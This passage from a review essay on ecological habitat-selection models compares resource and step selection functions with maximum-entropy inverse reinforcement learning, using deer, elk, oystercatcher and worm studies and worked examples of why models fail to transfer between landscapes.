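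Food is the leading candidate to explain the contrast between the French forests of Chizé and Trois-Fontaines, because neither has hunting or competition from red deer. But Chizé also has a different climate, with frequent summer droughts, and three forests are too few to separate the effects of such differences. The contrast does match Gaudry and colleagues' hypothesis that functional responses should appear where conditions are poor and not where they are good.

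La Petite Pierre is harder to interpret. Its deer face heavy hunting and share the forest with red deer, so they may choose shrubs to hide from hunters or to find enough food despite the competition. When shrubs were scarce, they turned to mature forest, which has the least food and the worst cover. Gaudry and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that other females may have been defending the better patches. That explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it.

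### When other animals get there first

How much food a deer finds in a meadow depends on how many other deer are eating there. The usual starting point for thinking about this is the *ideal free distribution*, which Fretwell and Lucas proposed in 1969. It assumes that animals know the quality of every habitat, can move wherever they like and compete equally well. Each animal goes where its fitness (its success in surviving and breeding) would be highest. The animals spread out until none could do better by moving, and fitness is then the same in every occupied habitat.

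Crowding doesn't always change the coefficient. For example, a meadow and a forest of equal size might both offer a fitness of 10 when empty, with each deer that arrives lowering fitness by 0.1 in the meadow and by 0.3 in the forest. Fitness is equal in the two habitats whenever the meadow holds three times as many deer as the forest, whether there are 12 deer in total or 80, so the coefficient for meadow is always ln 3, or about 1.1. McLoughlin, Morris and colleagues (2010), in *Considering ecological dynamics in resource selection functions*, describe this as the case where density has no effect on resource selection.

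A small change to the example removes that stability. Suppose fitness starts at 10 in the meadow and 6 in the forest, and each deer lowers it by 0.1 in the habitat where it settles. The first 40 deer all settle in the meadow, which lowers fitness there to 6 and makes the forest equally good. With 60 deer, 50 are in the meadow and 10 in the forest, and the coefficient is 1.6. With 100 deer, the split is 70 to 30 and the coefficient is 0.85. Northrup and colleagues describe a graph, called an isodar, that plots the density in one habitat against the density in the other when fitness is equal. Its intercept is the number of animals that must settle in the better habitat before any choose the other, which is 40 here.

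Avgar, Betini and Fryxell (2020), in *Habitat selection patterns are density dependent under the ideal free distribution*, extended this reasoning to more realistic ways of feeding. They write an animal's fitness in a habitat as

fitness = f + g,

where f is what it gains from food and g is what it gains from conditions that nobody can use up, such as temperature or shelter. In one of their two versions, the food term is

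f = s × aR/ρᶜ ÷ (1 + abR/ρᶜ).

R is the density of food, ρ the density of animals, s the benefit from each item eaten, a the rate at which an animal searches, b the time it takes to handle an item, and c the strength of interference between animals. Handling time limits how fast an animal can eat, even when food is abundant.

A case with two habitats shows what follows. Both have one unit of food, but one is safer, with g at 1.5 instead of 0.5. Avgar and colleagues set s to 10 and the other letters to 1 by default, which reduces the food term to 10/(1 + ρ). The animals spread out until

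10/(1 + ρ₁) + 1.5 = 10/(1 + ρ₂) + 0.5,

where ρ₁ is their density in the safer habitat. Solving this at three population sizes gives the following results.

| Average density of animals | Share in the safer habitat | Coefficient for the safer habitat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 74% | 1.06 |

As density increases, the coefficient falls and then rises again, even though safety is worth exactly one point throughout. When animals are scarce, a few extra neighbours cancel out that point, but those few are a large proportion of the population. At the middle density, a modest imbalance is enough. When the habitats are very crowded, each animal eats so little that adding one more hardly changes the food term, so it takes a very uneven distribution to offset the benefit of safety. An ecologist who fitted a resource selection function at the lowest density and applied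 it at the middle one would overstate use of the safer habitat by 20 percentage points.

Avgar and colleagues worked through 12 scenarios, combining six kinds of difference between the habitats with two feeding formulas. Selection strength depended on animal density in nine scenarios, on food density in eight, and on neither in only two. Their abstract describes the patterns as often non-monotonic, meaning that selection changes direction as density rises, but this occurred only when the habitats differed in conditions other than food. They conclude that there is "no reason to expect" the standard exponential models to transfer between places with different average densities of animals or food.

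The argument uses arbitrary values and no field data, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in any real population. It also assumes that animals know every habitat, which real animals don't. Avgar and colleagues argue that more realistic behaviour would be unlikely to remove the effect, and that territorial animals should be even more sensitive to density. Their reply is convincing about the existence of the effect but less so about its direction. In the table, the animals move towards safety as the population grows from 1 to 10. If each animal's risk of being caught falls in a crowd, as it often does, they should move towards food instead.

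### Evidence that density matters

Experiments on small animals support the theory. Avgar and colleagues cite work on *Daphnia*, tiny freshwater crustaceans, in which food was most plentiful at depths where the water was coldest. The animals gathered less around the food when it was in colder water, and later work showed that their distribution depended on how many there were. Flour beetles also balance warmth against food in a way that varies with density.

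For larger animals, the evidence comes mainly from comparing time periods. In *Density-dependent changes in elk resource selection over successional time scales*, Ruprecht, Wisdom and Clark (2023) found that elk changed how they selected logged forest as their population density changed, and concluded that logging may not benefit elk equally at every density. Logging lets in light, which helps forage grow, and each elk would presumably benefit more from the new growth when there are fewer elk to share it. But the elk avoided logged areas during the day for up to 28 years after logging and chose untreated forest instead, probably because they also needed cover.

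Population density can change enough to affect a model's predictions while the model is still in use. In Riding Mountain National Park, Manitoba, managers cut the density of elk from 1.2 to 0.4 per square kilometre between 2000 and 2011. McLoughlin and colleagues cite a study in which Boyce and colleagues fitted separate models to five species of forest songbird in each of seven years. The models differed strikingly from year to year, and an average across all the years predicted some years poorly. Boyce and colleagues proposed that changes in the birds' numbers explained the differences. McLoughlin and colleagues add that most studies take place at a single density, so researchers can't detect the problem.

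The ideal free distribution may still misdescribe how density affects habitat use. It implies that animals in different habitats should do equally well, but *The adaptive value of density-dependent habitat specialization and social network centrality* found that at high density, Canadian caribou that specialised in particular habitats bred more successfully than generalists. The specialists were also less social, perhaps because they were avoiding competitors. If so, crowding makes individuals differ more in their habitat use, and an average coefficient describes fewer of them as the population grows.

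### Places an animal already knows

A deer that has lived in a valley for years knows where the food is and which thickets are safe, and it may return to a place just because it knows it. The analyst's map doesn't include this familiarity. Dejeante, Lemaire‐Patin and Chamaillé‐Jammes (2025), in *How Can Overlooking Social Interactions, Space Familiarity or Other “Invisible Landscapes”…*, simulated animals to find out what happens when a model leaves familiarity out.

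Each simulation placed 500 animals on a grid of 100 by 100 cells for 1,000 time steps. There were two habitats, one of them good. At every step an animal considered 100 nearby locations and picked one with a probability proportional to

w = exp(β₁ × habitat + β₂ × familiarity + β₃ × recent use).

Familiarity was 1 for any cell the animal had visited before and 0 otherwise. Recent use was the number of visits by any of the animals over the previous 20 steps. The researchers knew the true coefficients because they had chosen them. They then estimated the habitat coefficient from the tracks in the usual way, leaving out familiarity and recent use.

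In the most fully illustrated case, the true coefficients were 4 for habitat and 2 for familiarity, and other animals had no influence. The estimated habitat coefficient was 4.7. Because the coefficient is an exponent, this error doubles the inferred preference for good habitat, other things being equal, from a factor of about 55 to 110.

The excess comes from a feedback loop in which animals spend more time in good habitat, become familiar with more of it, and return because it is familiar. In a model that contains only habitat, all of these visits count towards the habitat coefficient. Attraction to places that other animals had recently used also inflated the coefficient, while avoidance of used or familiar places reduced it. With some combinations the two errors cancelled out, so a model can produce an accurate habitat coefficient even when it omits two real influences. When neither influence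 was present, the method recovered the true value apart from random noise.

Dejeante and colleagues next let good habitat spread from west to east in four stages, with the animals starting at the western edge. They compared three sets of predictions with where the animals went.

| Habitat coefficient | Familiarity in the prediction? | How well it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 (estimated) | No | Badly, and worse with each stage |
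| 4 (true) | No | About as badly |
| 4.7 (estimated) | Yes | Mostly well |

The first model predicted that the animals would follow good habitat further than they did. The second result is the most informative, because it means that correcting the habitat coefficient was not enough. Animals attached to familiar ground moved around less and were slow to reach good habitat they had never visited, and a model without memory could not represent that.

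These simulated animals never forgot a place and remembered poor ground as well as good, so Dejeante and colleagues claim to know the direction of the bias but not its size in nature. They also cite work on the reverse mistake. Animals keep going back to places with a physical feature they want, and if the map lacks that feature, a model that includes familiarity will show a false attraction to familiar places.

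*Preference and familiarity mediate spatial responses of a large herbivore* avoided that ambiguity with an experiment in which researchers controlled wild roe deer's access to feeding sites and tracked the deer with GPS collars. When the deer lost their preferred site, they explored more, and their home ranges grew and shifted. Deer that had relied most on the feeding sites adjusted their movements most. The deer later returned to the familiar site although other food of equal value was available, so a map of food alone would not have predicted where they went.

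Ecologists can seldom include this kind of knowledge in a model, because they rarely know where an animal had been before they collared it. Reintroduced animals are an exception, since they start learning the place on the day of release. Memory also makes transfer harder, because the coefficients of a model fitted to long-settled deer reflect their attachment to particular places, which a new landscape doesn't contain.

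### Has the animal's goal changed?

The causes so far have different implications for inferring an animal's goal. In the table, "goal" means what the animal is trying to obtain, such as food, safety or surviving young, not the habitat where it finds them.

| What differs between places | Does the goal differ? | Evidence that it alters selection |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of habitats | No | Simulations with fixed rules; consistent patterns in tracked animals |
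| Food within a mapped habitat | No | Forage measurements in three French forests |
| Number of competitors | No | Theory; experiments on *Daphnia* and beetles; comparisons of elk |
| Familiar places | Debatable | Simulation; feeding-site experiment on roe deer |
| Presence of other animals | Debatable | Simulation |
| Hunters or predators | No, only the danger | A suggested explanation at La Petite Pierre |
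| Breeding status, temperament or habits | Often | Differences among storks, caribou and Manitoba elk |

Familiarity is debatable because the roe deer's return can be explained in two ways. They may have known the escape routes, in which case familiarity was a means to safety. Or they may simply have been attached to the place, in which case two deer with different pasts want different things even if they are otherwise alike. The last row is also debatable. A stork that has lost its brood no longer needs to carry food to a nest, so it seeks different things this month, but it would seek the same things as before if it had chicks again.

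In the simulations, researchers change one influence and hold everything else fixed. This shows that the influence alone can shift a coefficient, but not that it did so in any particular real landscape. The experiments on feeding sites, *Daphnia* and beetles come closer to showing that, though none tested whether a habitat model fitted in one landscape would fail in another.

Most explanations for actual failures have much weaker support. Researchers proposed berries as the explanation for the bears, bird numbers for the songbirds and fishing boats for the grey petrels after seeing the predictions go wrong. Unmeasured prey could explain the poor spatial predictions in the Southern Ocean. All of these explanations are plausible, but plausible explanations are easy to find because almost any two places differ in food, crowding, danger and history at once. A suspected cause becomes convincing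 only when researchers measure it in both places, add it to the model and find that it improves the failed map.

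## Is a selection coefficient a reward or a policy?

Habitat models have often failed in new places, but whether those failures count against inferred rewards depends on whether a selection coefficient describes a reward or a policy. A step selection function (SSF) gives the probability of each step an animal might take from its current location, so it is a policy, and fitting one to a track is a form of behaviour cloning. Yet under some conditions its coefficients equal the reward that an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method would infer from the same track. The two approaches then make the same predictions, and the same errors, about a new landscape.

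### Two formulas for one step

The IRL method that most resembles a habitat model is *maximum-entropy IRL*. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced it to deal with two problems. The first is that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every track. The second is that real drivers take odd routes, and often no useful reward makes those routes the best available.

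Their solution gives each possible path a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the total reward along the path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Many other distributions would match the features of the recorded paths, such as the average number of miles on motorways. This one has the highest *entropy*, meaning it spreads probability as evenly as the match allows.

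Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the trips and tested them on the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. They used the same weights for trips to different destinations, which is a mild form of transfer, since the roads stayed the same.

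Gleave and Toyer derive a version that works one step at a time and discounts the future. Suppose that each move has a certain outcome and that the reward depends only on the map cell the animal enters. The probability of moving from cell s to cell s′ is then

P(s′) = exp(r(s′) + γV(s′)) / Σⱼ exp(r(j) + γV(j)),

where the sum runs over every cell j within reach of s. Here r is the reward, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the animal cares about later steps. V is the value of what can follow:

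V(s) = ln Σⱼ exp(r(j) + γV(j)).

V is high for a cell that leads to good places, and somewhat higher if it leads to many of them. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes connect two points, and two of the routes share their first turning. Their model makes the three routes equally likely, so the traveller takes the shared turning two times in three.

An SSF describes the same step as

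P(s′) = exp(βx(s′)) / Σⱼ exp(βx(j)),

where x stands for the habitat features of a cell. If the reward is also a weighted sum of features, r = θx, the two formulas differ only by the term γV. The movement kernel that many SSFs include makes no difference to this comparison, because an IRL model can count long or awkward steps as a cost. An SSF is therefore maximum-entropy IRL for an animal that looks no further than its next step. For an animal that does look further, the coefficients β have to absorb whatever V contributes.

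### When every place is one step away

If the animal can reach any cell in one step, it has the same options wherever it stands. V, which is a sum over those options, is therefore constant.

The deer's range is 30% forest and 70% meadow. Suppose we divide it into 100 cells, with a reward of 1.25 for forest cells, so that exp(r) is 3.5, and a reward of 0 for meadow cells. With γ at 0.9, V is about 52 everywhere, which adds about 46 points to every cell's score. This doesn't change the probabilities, because adding the same number to every option multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, an identity Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. Each forest cell gets 3.5/(30 × 3.5 + 70), or 2%, so the 30 together get 60%, which matches the deer's actual use of forest.

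The reward that best explains this track is therefore 1.25, the same as the coefficient of the resource selection function (RSF). *Individual environmental niches in mobile organisms* notes that traditional resource selection models assume that all locations in the area are equally accessible. The two values match because this condition makes V constant.

In the second valley, with 10% forest, the inferred reward and the RSF both predict 28% use of forest. Re-planning adds nothing because the deer can go anywhere at any time, and no step opens up or closes off another. The RSF therefore transfers as well as the reward does, and if the deer in fact needs a fixed number of hours in forest, both predictions are wrong by the same amount. Describing the inferred 1.25 as the deer's goal, as an engineer might, does not make it transfer better than the ecologist's coefficient.

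### When a step leads somewhere

Most animals can't cross their range between collar readings, so where they step now affects what they can reach next. Suppose a strip of bare gravel runs along a stream to a patch of food, with heath beside it. Neither gravel nor heath has any reward of its own. A deer at the end away from the food can step onto either, but V is 2 points higher on the gravel because it leads to the food.

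When γ is 0.9, the gravel's score is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points higher than the heath's, so the deer chooses gravel over heath at odds of exp(1.8), or about 6 to 1. An ecologist who fits an SSF to many such choices gets a coefficient of 1.8 for gravel and might report that deer select it strongly.

In another valley, gravel and heath give access to equally good ground. V is now the same for both, so the deer is equally likely to choose either. The SSF still predicts odds of 6 to 1, which puts the deer on gravel 86% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model assigns zero to gravel and a positive number to food, so when the analyst re-plans with the new map, V comes out equal and the prediction is correct. In this case the claim made for rewards holds for the reason its supporters give, which is that the deer still wants food even where the layout no longer makes gravel a better way to reach it.

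The ecologist could fix the SSF by adding distance to food as a feature, which would work well for one food patch. With several patches, a river and a road, the ecologist would have to work out in advance which destinations matter and how the routes to them combine, which is what re-planning does.

The coefficient for gravel also depends on how often the collar records the deer's position. If it does so every four hours instead of every 15 minutes, the deer may cross the gravel and reach the food between readings. The track then shows a step to the food but none onto the gravel, so the model attributes the movement to the food instead of the gravel. With longer intervals, the deer can reach more of its range in one step, which makes V flatter and brings the coefficients closer to rewards. But longer intervals also discard most of what an SSF can reveal about movement.

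Michelot (2018), in *Inference in MCMC step selection models*, warns that inferences from SSFs depend on the movement model and don't readily predict long-term use of space. The paper develops an alternative movement rule under which the animal's locations settle, over many steps, into an explicit long-run distribution. The same model therefore describes both single steps and long-term use. But its coefficients still describe how much animals use a place, and the deer uses gravel only to reach the food beyond it.

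### Economists draw the same line

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of economics that infers people's preferences from repeated choices. Economists call models that infer preferences *structural* and models that only summarise behaviour *reduced-form*. Rawat and Rust liken this distinction to the one between IRL and imitation.

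A reduced-form model can predict the effect of a change if the data already contain enough variation of the same kind. Generalised functional response (GFR) models from ecology, which treat the mix of habitats as another variable, are an example. For changes with no close precedent, Rawat and Rust think that only a structural model can predict the effect. They cite work on Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied too little for economists to predict the effect of a cut directly from past data, so they estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and computed how owners would behave under other tax rates.

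The argument is sound, but the Danish forecast is only as accurate as the preferences behind it, and the same is true of any forecast for the deer. If the analyst assumes that the deer cares only about its next step, so that γ is 0, a reward of 1.8 for gravel explains the original track perfectly. But it also predicts odds of 6 to 1 in the valley where gravel leads nowhere, the same as the SSF. Inferring a reward has not improved the prediction, because the inferred reward includes part of what belongs in V.

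Tracks from a second landscape can expose such mistakes if that landscape differs enough from the first. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states, one of which the agent wants to be in. The agent's actions have no effect on which state comes next in one training environment, and almost none in the other. Behaviour reveals little about a goal when the agent's choices have so little effect, so a reward with the sign reversed, which penalises the state the agent wants, explains the behaviour in both environments nearly as well as the true reward. In a third environment, where actions do decide whether the agent stays in the good state, an agent following the reversed reward leaves it.

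### A goal about time

The animal that spends 72% of its time in meadow, however much meadow there is, raises a different problem. One goal that would produce this behaviour is to maximise

0.72 ln t + 0.28 ln(1 − t),

where t is the share of time it spends in meadow. The logarithms build in diminishing returns. At t = 10%, a little more time in meadow is worth 0.72/0.1 = 7.2 per unit of time, and a little more time in forest is worth only 0.28/0.9 = 0.31. At t = 90% the figures are 0.8 and 2.8, so the animal would gain by going back to the trees. The two are equal at t = 72%.

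This goal does not depend on the amount of meadow in the landscape. An analyst who knew the goal and re-planned for each landscape would correctly predict 72% wherever the animal can freely reach both habitats.

IRL as ecologists would most naturally apply it, with a reward for each type of habitat, can't recover this goal. If an hour in meadow is always worth a points and an hour in forest b points, an animal that spends a fraction t of its time in meadow earns at + b(1 − t) points per hour. This is a straight line in t, so a perfect maximiser would spend all its time in whichever habitat had the higher reward. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for randomness in the animal's choices, so it predicts a mixture of the two habitats. But where every cell is one step away, that mixture follows the RSF formula and shifts with availability. The analyst would infer a reward of 2.33 for meadow in one landscape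 and −1.25 in another, even though the animal had the same goal in both.

The value of another hour in meadow depends on how many hours the animal has already spent there, so the reward has to depend on the animal's condition as well as its location. Hunger is the obvious condition to include. In a made-up example, the animal is hungry at 72% of its steps, on a schedule set by the time of day, and every cell is again one step away. A meadow cell is worth 6 points more than a forest cell when the animal is hungry and 6 points less when it is full. To show how much including hunger can help, the table compares this reward with one that ignores hunger and fits the animal's behaviour where meadow covers 20% of the land.

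| Meadow's share of the land | Predicted use, reward for habitat alone | Use with the reward for habitat and hunger |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% | 72% |
| 90% | 99% | 73% |

The small drift in the last column comes from the randomness of the choices. A full animal surrounded by meadow occasionally steps into it by mistake.

Including hunger improves a policy as much as a reward, so this result doesn't favor either. An SSF fitted separately to hungry and full animals would have coefficients of 6 and −6, and would predict the same figures as the reward that includes hunger. A reward has an advantage only when the deer has to plan around its hunger. If the meadow is an hour's walk away, a deer has to set off before its reserves run low, and how long before depends on the distance. Re-planning with the reward recalculates the departure time for a new valley, while the copied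 policy keeps the old timing.

### What the collar doesn't record

A GPS collar doesn't record hunger, fear or fatigue. Northrup and colleagues point out that an animal's decisions often depend on its state, so analysts often estimate average selection over an unknown mixture of states. In the example, an analyst who pooled all the steps where meadow covers 20% of the land would get a coefficient of about 2.3, even though the true value is always either 6 or −6.

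The average can also change even if the goal and the map stay the same. In another valley with richer meadow grass, the animal would fill its stomach sooner and might be hungry at only half of its steps. If the two habitats cover equal areas, its use of meadow would then fall from 72% to 50%, and the coefficient from 0.94 to 0.

Maximum-entropy IRL allows for some hidden influences. Kang proves that its formula also describes an agent that always picks its best option but sees things the observer doesn't, such as a wasp on a particular branch. The observer can't tell from the data whether an agent is of this kind or chooses partly at random. The proof requires the hidden influences to be independent from one step to the next. A wasp might meet this condition, but hunger doesn't, because a deer that is hungry at noon will probably still be hungry at 12:15.

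Analysts can spot a missing state, such as hunger, by comparing predicted visit lengths with observed ones. If an animal can reach every cell at each step and chooses meadow 72% of the time regardless of its past, its average meadow visit lasts 1/0.28, or about 3.6, steps. That is about 54 minutes with a reading every 15 minutes. A deer that grazes in the meadow for four hours at a stretch and then rests elsewhere for two has nearly the same average use of meadow, but a model without hunger predicts visits that are much too short. A slow animal in a large meadow also takes a while to leave, so long visits don't prove that hunger is the cause. But if a model accounts for movement and still predicts visits that are much too short, it is probably missing something about the animal.

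Ecologists can sometimes use a stand-in for the hidden state. Time of day worked well for the Bavarian roe deer, and hours since the last visit to a feeding area might also work. Statistical methods can also infer a changing state from the movements themselves. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for mice that switch objectives while hunting crickets.

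A stand-in for hunger and fear, such as time of day, may itself fail to transfer. Deer that feed at night because people are about by day could feed at noon in a valley without people. A model that relied on time of day would then be right to let behavior vary with the animal's state, but it would predict the wrong feeding times.

### Do coefficients reveal what animals want?

Many ecologists read more into coefficients than this comparison suggests they should. Florko and colleagues write that RSFs can assume that the conditions an animal selects provide desirable resources. Northrup and colleagues go further and come close to calling the coefficient a reward. Starting from the ideal free distribution, they infer that a more strongly selected habitat offered a higher *perceived fitness payoff* at the time of selection.

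Northrup and colleagues set out the assumptions behind this inference, which they think ecologists underappreciate. The mapped features must approximate what the animal perceives, and the tracking must last long enough to capture its steady behaviour. The cues it relies on must still indicate what they indicated when the behaviour evolved, and the value of a habitat must fall as competitors fill it. They accept that these assumptions may rarely all hold at once, particularly where people dominate the landscape.

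Even if they do hold, the payoff of a step is the sum of its immediate reward, r, and the discounted value of where it leads, γV. For the deer at the start of the gravel, stepping onto it has a higher expected payoff, so the generous reading is correct about that choice. But all of the extra payoff comes from V, which depends on the valley. The coefficient measures r + γV, while a reward that transfers has to be r alone.

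The goal about time is harder to reconcile with this reading. When the animal spends 72% of its time in meadow, an extra minute in either habitat is worth the same to it. An ecologist would nevertheless report a coefficient of 2.33 where meadow is scarce and −1.25 where it is common, so neither coefficient indicates which habitat is worth more at the margin. The reading could still hold "at the time of selection" if the ecologist fitted separate coefficients for hungry and full animals, because a hungry animal does gain more from meadow at that moment. However, most published coefficients pool data from both states.

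Reserving the word "preference" for selection when all habitats are equally available does not help either. With equal areas of meadow and forest, the coefficient for this animal is 0.94. We can fairly use that coefficient to compare the animal with others, but if we treated it as a reward, we would predict 96% use of meadow where meadow covers 90% of the land.

Beyer and colleagues, who devised this example, warned that estimates of preference do not reveal an animal's underlying motivation. They are right about coefficients pooled over hours and seasons, but tracks can still contain information about motivation. The red deer's daily shift between pasture and forest is good evidence that they want both food and cover, but a single coefficient for pasture hides that shift by averaging over the day.

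### Which failures count against what

The table sorts the main kinds of failure by whether they would affect a copied policy, a reward for the mapped habitats combined with re-planning, or both. A copied policy here has fixed coefficients for the same mapped features.

| What happens | Would a copied policy fail? | Would a reward for mapped habitats fail? | What would repair the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
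| Use of pasture rises more slowly than its area | Yes | Yes | Hunger, or a stand-in such as time of day |
| Shrubs hold different food in different forests | Yes | Yes | A measure of food in place of "shrub" |
| The number of competitors changes | Yes | Yes | Their numbers and how they respond |
| Roe deer return to a familiar site when other food is as good | Perhaps not | Yes | Knowledge of places |
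| Gravel no longer leads to food | Yes | No | Re-planning |

Failures in the top three rows count against both approaches as people usually apply them. They don't show that animals lack stable goals or that a better reward would fail. They also don't favor rewards over policies, because the missing information would often help a copied policy too. Competitors are a partial exception, because each animal's best choice may depend on where the others go. In that case, an analyst with the right reward could compute how a larger population would spread out, while an analyst who copied a policy at one density would need tracks from other densities.

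The roe deer's return to their familiar feeding site is evidence against a reward for food alone. That reward predicts indifference between two sites with equal food, whereas copying where the deer used to go would have predicted their return. Similarly, even the correct habitat coefficient poorly predicted the movements of simulated animals that stayed on familiar ground. When animals move by habit, an analyst who re-plans from a simple reward will overestimate how quickly they adapt.

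Only the gravel example is evidence against copying policies but not against inferring rewards, and that example is a calculation. None of the failed maps of real animals isolates this difference. The Montana elk models were RSFs, so if the elk could readily reach all the ground that the researchers counted as available, maximum-entropy IRL with the same features would have inferred the same coefficients. IRL would also have had the same trouble with herds that responded to roads in opposite ways.

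The grizzly bear study comes closer to testing a copied policy, because its simulated bears followed fitted SSFs through new ecosystems, with mixed results. But Sells and colleagues did not infer a reward from the same tracks, so we can't tell whether simulating bears that planned ahead would have produced a better map.

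## Do models that give the animal a goal and let it re-plan transfer better?

Sells and colleagues' simulated grizzlies chose each step using coefficients fitted in Montana, without planning a route. Ecologists who study shorebirds have long instead given each simulated bird a goal, surviving the winter, and let it work out where to feed whenever the estuary changes. Tests of these models are the closest ecology has come to testing the claim about rewards, but nobody inferred the goal from the birds' movements. Other researchers have inferred rewards from the movements of seabirds, worms and mice, but have tested them mostly in the environments where the data were collected.

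### Oystercatchers at low tide

Oystercatchers are wading birds that spend the winter on estuaries, where many eat mussels at low tide. Planners want to know how many would die if a port covered part of the mud or people harvested more shellfish. Past death rates on an estuary are a poor guide to conditions that have never occurred there. In *Predicting mortality in novel environments*, Stillman, Goss-Custard and colleagues (2000) built a model that assumes every bird always behaves so as to maximise its fitness. They argue that this will remain true however much conditions change, whereas relationships fitted to past data may no longer hold. Ng and Russell (2000) made a similar argument for rewards.

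The model follows each bird through the winter. At low tide, the bird compares the mussel beds and feeds where it can eat fastest, given the food there and the other birds competing for it. If it needs more food, it feeds in nearby fields while the tide covers the mussels. It stores any surplus as fat and draws on that fat when it falls short. A bird that runs out of fat starves. The predicted mortality is the share of birds that starve.

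A made-up estuary has two mussel beds. A bird gets 100 kilojoules an hour on the rich bed and 60 on the poor one, minus 1 for every bird feeding on the same bed. It needs 480 kilojoules a day, has eight hours of low tide, and can get up to 160 kilojoules more from the fields. The birds spread out until none could eat faster by switching beds.

| Situation | Birds on the rich bed | Daily energy from mussels, per bird | From fields | Shortfall |
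|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 birds, both beds | 40 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 birds, both beds | 60 | 320 | 160 | 0 |
| 100 birds, both beds | 70 | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| 80 birds, poor bed built over | 80 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

With 2,400 kilojoules of fat, a bird would last 30 days in the third situation and 15 in the fourth. The birds' goal and abilities are the same in every situation. An ecologist who copied the behaviour of the 40 birds would have concluded that oystercatchers never use the poor bed or the fields, and wrongly predicted that 80 birds would starve. In real populations the birds also differ in skill, so some starve long before others.

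### How the shorebird models did in new conditions

Stillman and colleagues tuned their model to match the starvation rates of juvenile, immature and adult birds in 1976–80. They then used it to predict starvation in other years between 1980 and 1991, when the population was larger than in the tuning years. The model correctly predicted that mortality would rise with density. It also accurately predicted how the birds divided themselves among the mussel beds, and did reasonably well at predicting how long they fed and when they switched to feeding in the fields.

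This is better evidence of transfer than a good score on withheld locations, because crowding is one of the changes that make fixed coefficients unreliable. But the test used the same population, and the main change was an increase in the number of birds.

It's also unclear how much re-planning contributed. The predictions depended more on the birds' energy budgets than on the details of their behaviour. When Stillman and colleagues replaced the detailed foraging calculations with a simple curve relating food intake to mussel biomass, the model kept much of its accuracy. They add that the behavioural details still mattered, since the predictions rest on them. Running the model again with the same energy budgets, but with birds that stick to their old beds and feeding hours, could measure how much re-planning contributed.

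Goss-Custard, Burton and colleagues (2006), in *Test of a behavior-based individual-based model*, tested a model of this kind on a shorebird population that had lost some of its intertidal feeding ground. They first adjusted the model to match mortality before the loss, and it then predicted an increase in mortality close to the one observed. The loss affected the birds mainly by crowding them, so this was again largely a test of how well the model handles density.

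A third test moved to the Wash, a large bay in eastern England. Stillman, West and colleagues (2004), in *An individual behaviour-based model*, used shellfish, bird and climate data from the Wash to predict how oystercatcher mortality varied from year to year. Using local data on food and weather is fair, because re-planning requires a description of the new environment. But tuning a model to death rates at the new site would give it part of the answer in advance. Goss-Custard and colleagues tuned their model to death rates from before the habitat loss, so they tested only the predicted change in mortality, not its level.

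*Predicting site quality for shorebird communities* models nine shorebird species on the Humber estuary. The model accurately predicted where the birds fed when its rule was that birds not at risk of starving accept any patch that meets their needs, rather than always choosing the best one. Either rule could maximise fitness, because extra food may do little for a bird that already has enough, so evolutionary theory doesn't determine which rule to use. If ecologists choose the one that best matches the local bird counts, they are inferring part of the goal from behaviour after all.

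Ecologists have applied these models widely. Stillman (2023) lists uses ranging from cockle fishing in Strangford Lough to wind farms and scoter ducks in Liverpool Bay.

### Assumed goals and inferred ones

The goal in the shorebird models comes from evolutionary theory, and researchers measure the birds' energy needs and feeding rates directly, whereas IRL would have to infer the goal from tracks. The shorebird results suggest that re-planning works in new conditions when the goal is roughly right and the new environment is well described, but they don't show that researchers could infer such a goal from behaviour.

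It is also unusually easy to guess that a bird's goal in winter is survival, because it has no eggs or chicks then. A female deer in June has to feed herself, hide her fawn and avoid predators, and it is harder to work out from theory how she weighs these.

Matthiopoulos, Fieberg and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing the link between habitat selection and animal population dynamics*, go part of the way towards inferring the animal's goal. They estimate a habitat's apparent suitability from how much animals use it, and separately estimate its contribution to fitness by also using data on how fast populations grow in different environments and at different densities. Births and deaths can show, for example, whether animals would do badly in a landscape made up entirely of the habitat they select, which a selection coefficient can't show. The method predicted population growth better than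 models that ignored space, but they illustrated it only with simulated animals.

### Rewards inferred from seabirds and worms

Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018), in *Can AI predict animal movements?*, used IRL to fill gaps in the GPS tracks of streaked shearwaters. They learned a reward from the recorded parts of the tracks, which indicated the environmental features the birds preferred, and used it to find the most likely route across each gap. They report several advantages over standard interpolation, including the ability to fill large gaps. The method relies on the reward to plan a route between two known points. But the gaps are in waters where the bird was already flying, so filling them doesn't test the reward in a new environment. Takemura, Suzuki and colleagues used IRL to study what influences the foraging routes of black-tailed gulls, more to explain the routes than to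 predict them.

The worm study came closer to testing transfer because it used three environments. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018, *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*) raised the worm *C. elegans* at 20 °C with plenty of food. They then placed 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. The temperature ranged from 14 to 20 °C, 17 to 23 °C or 20 to 26 °C, and the worms gathered near 20 °C in all three cases.

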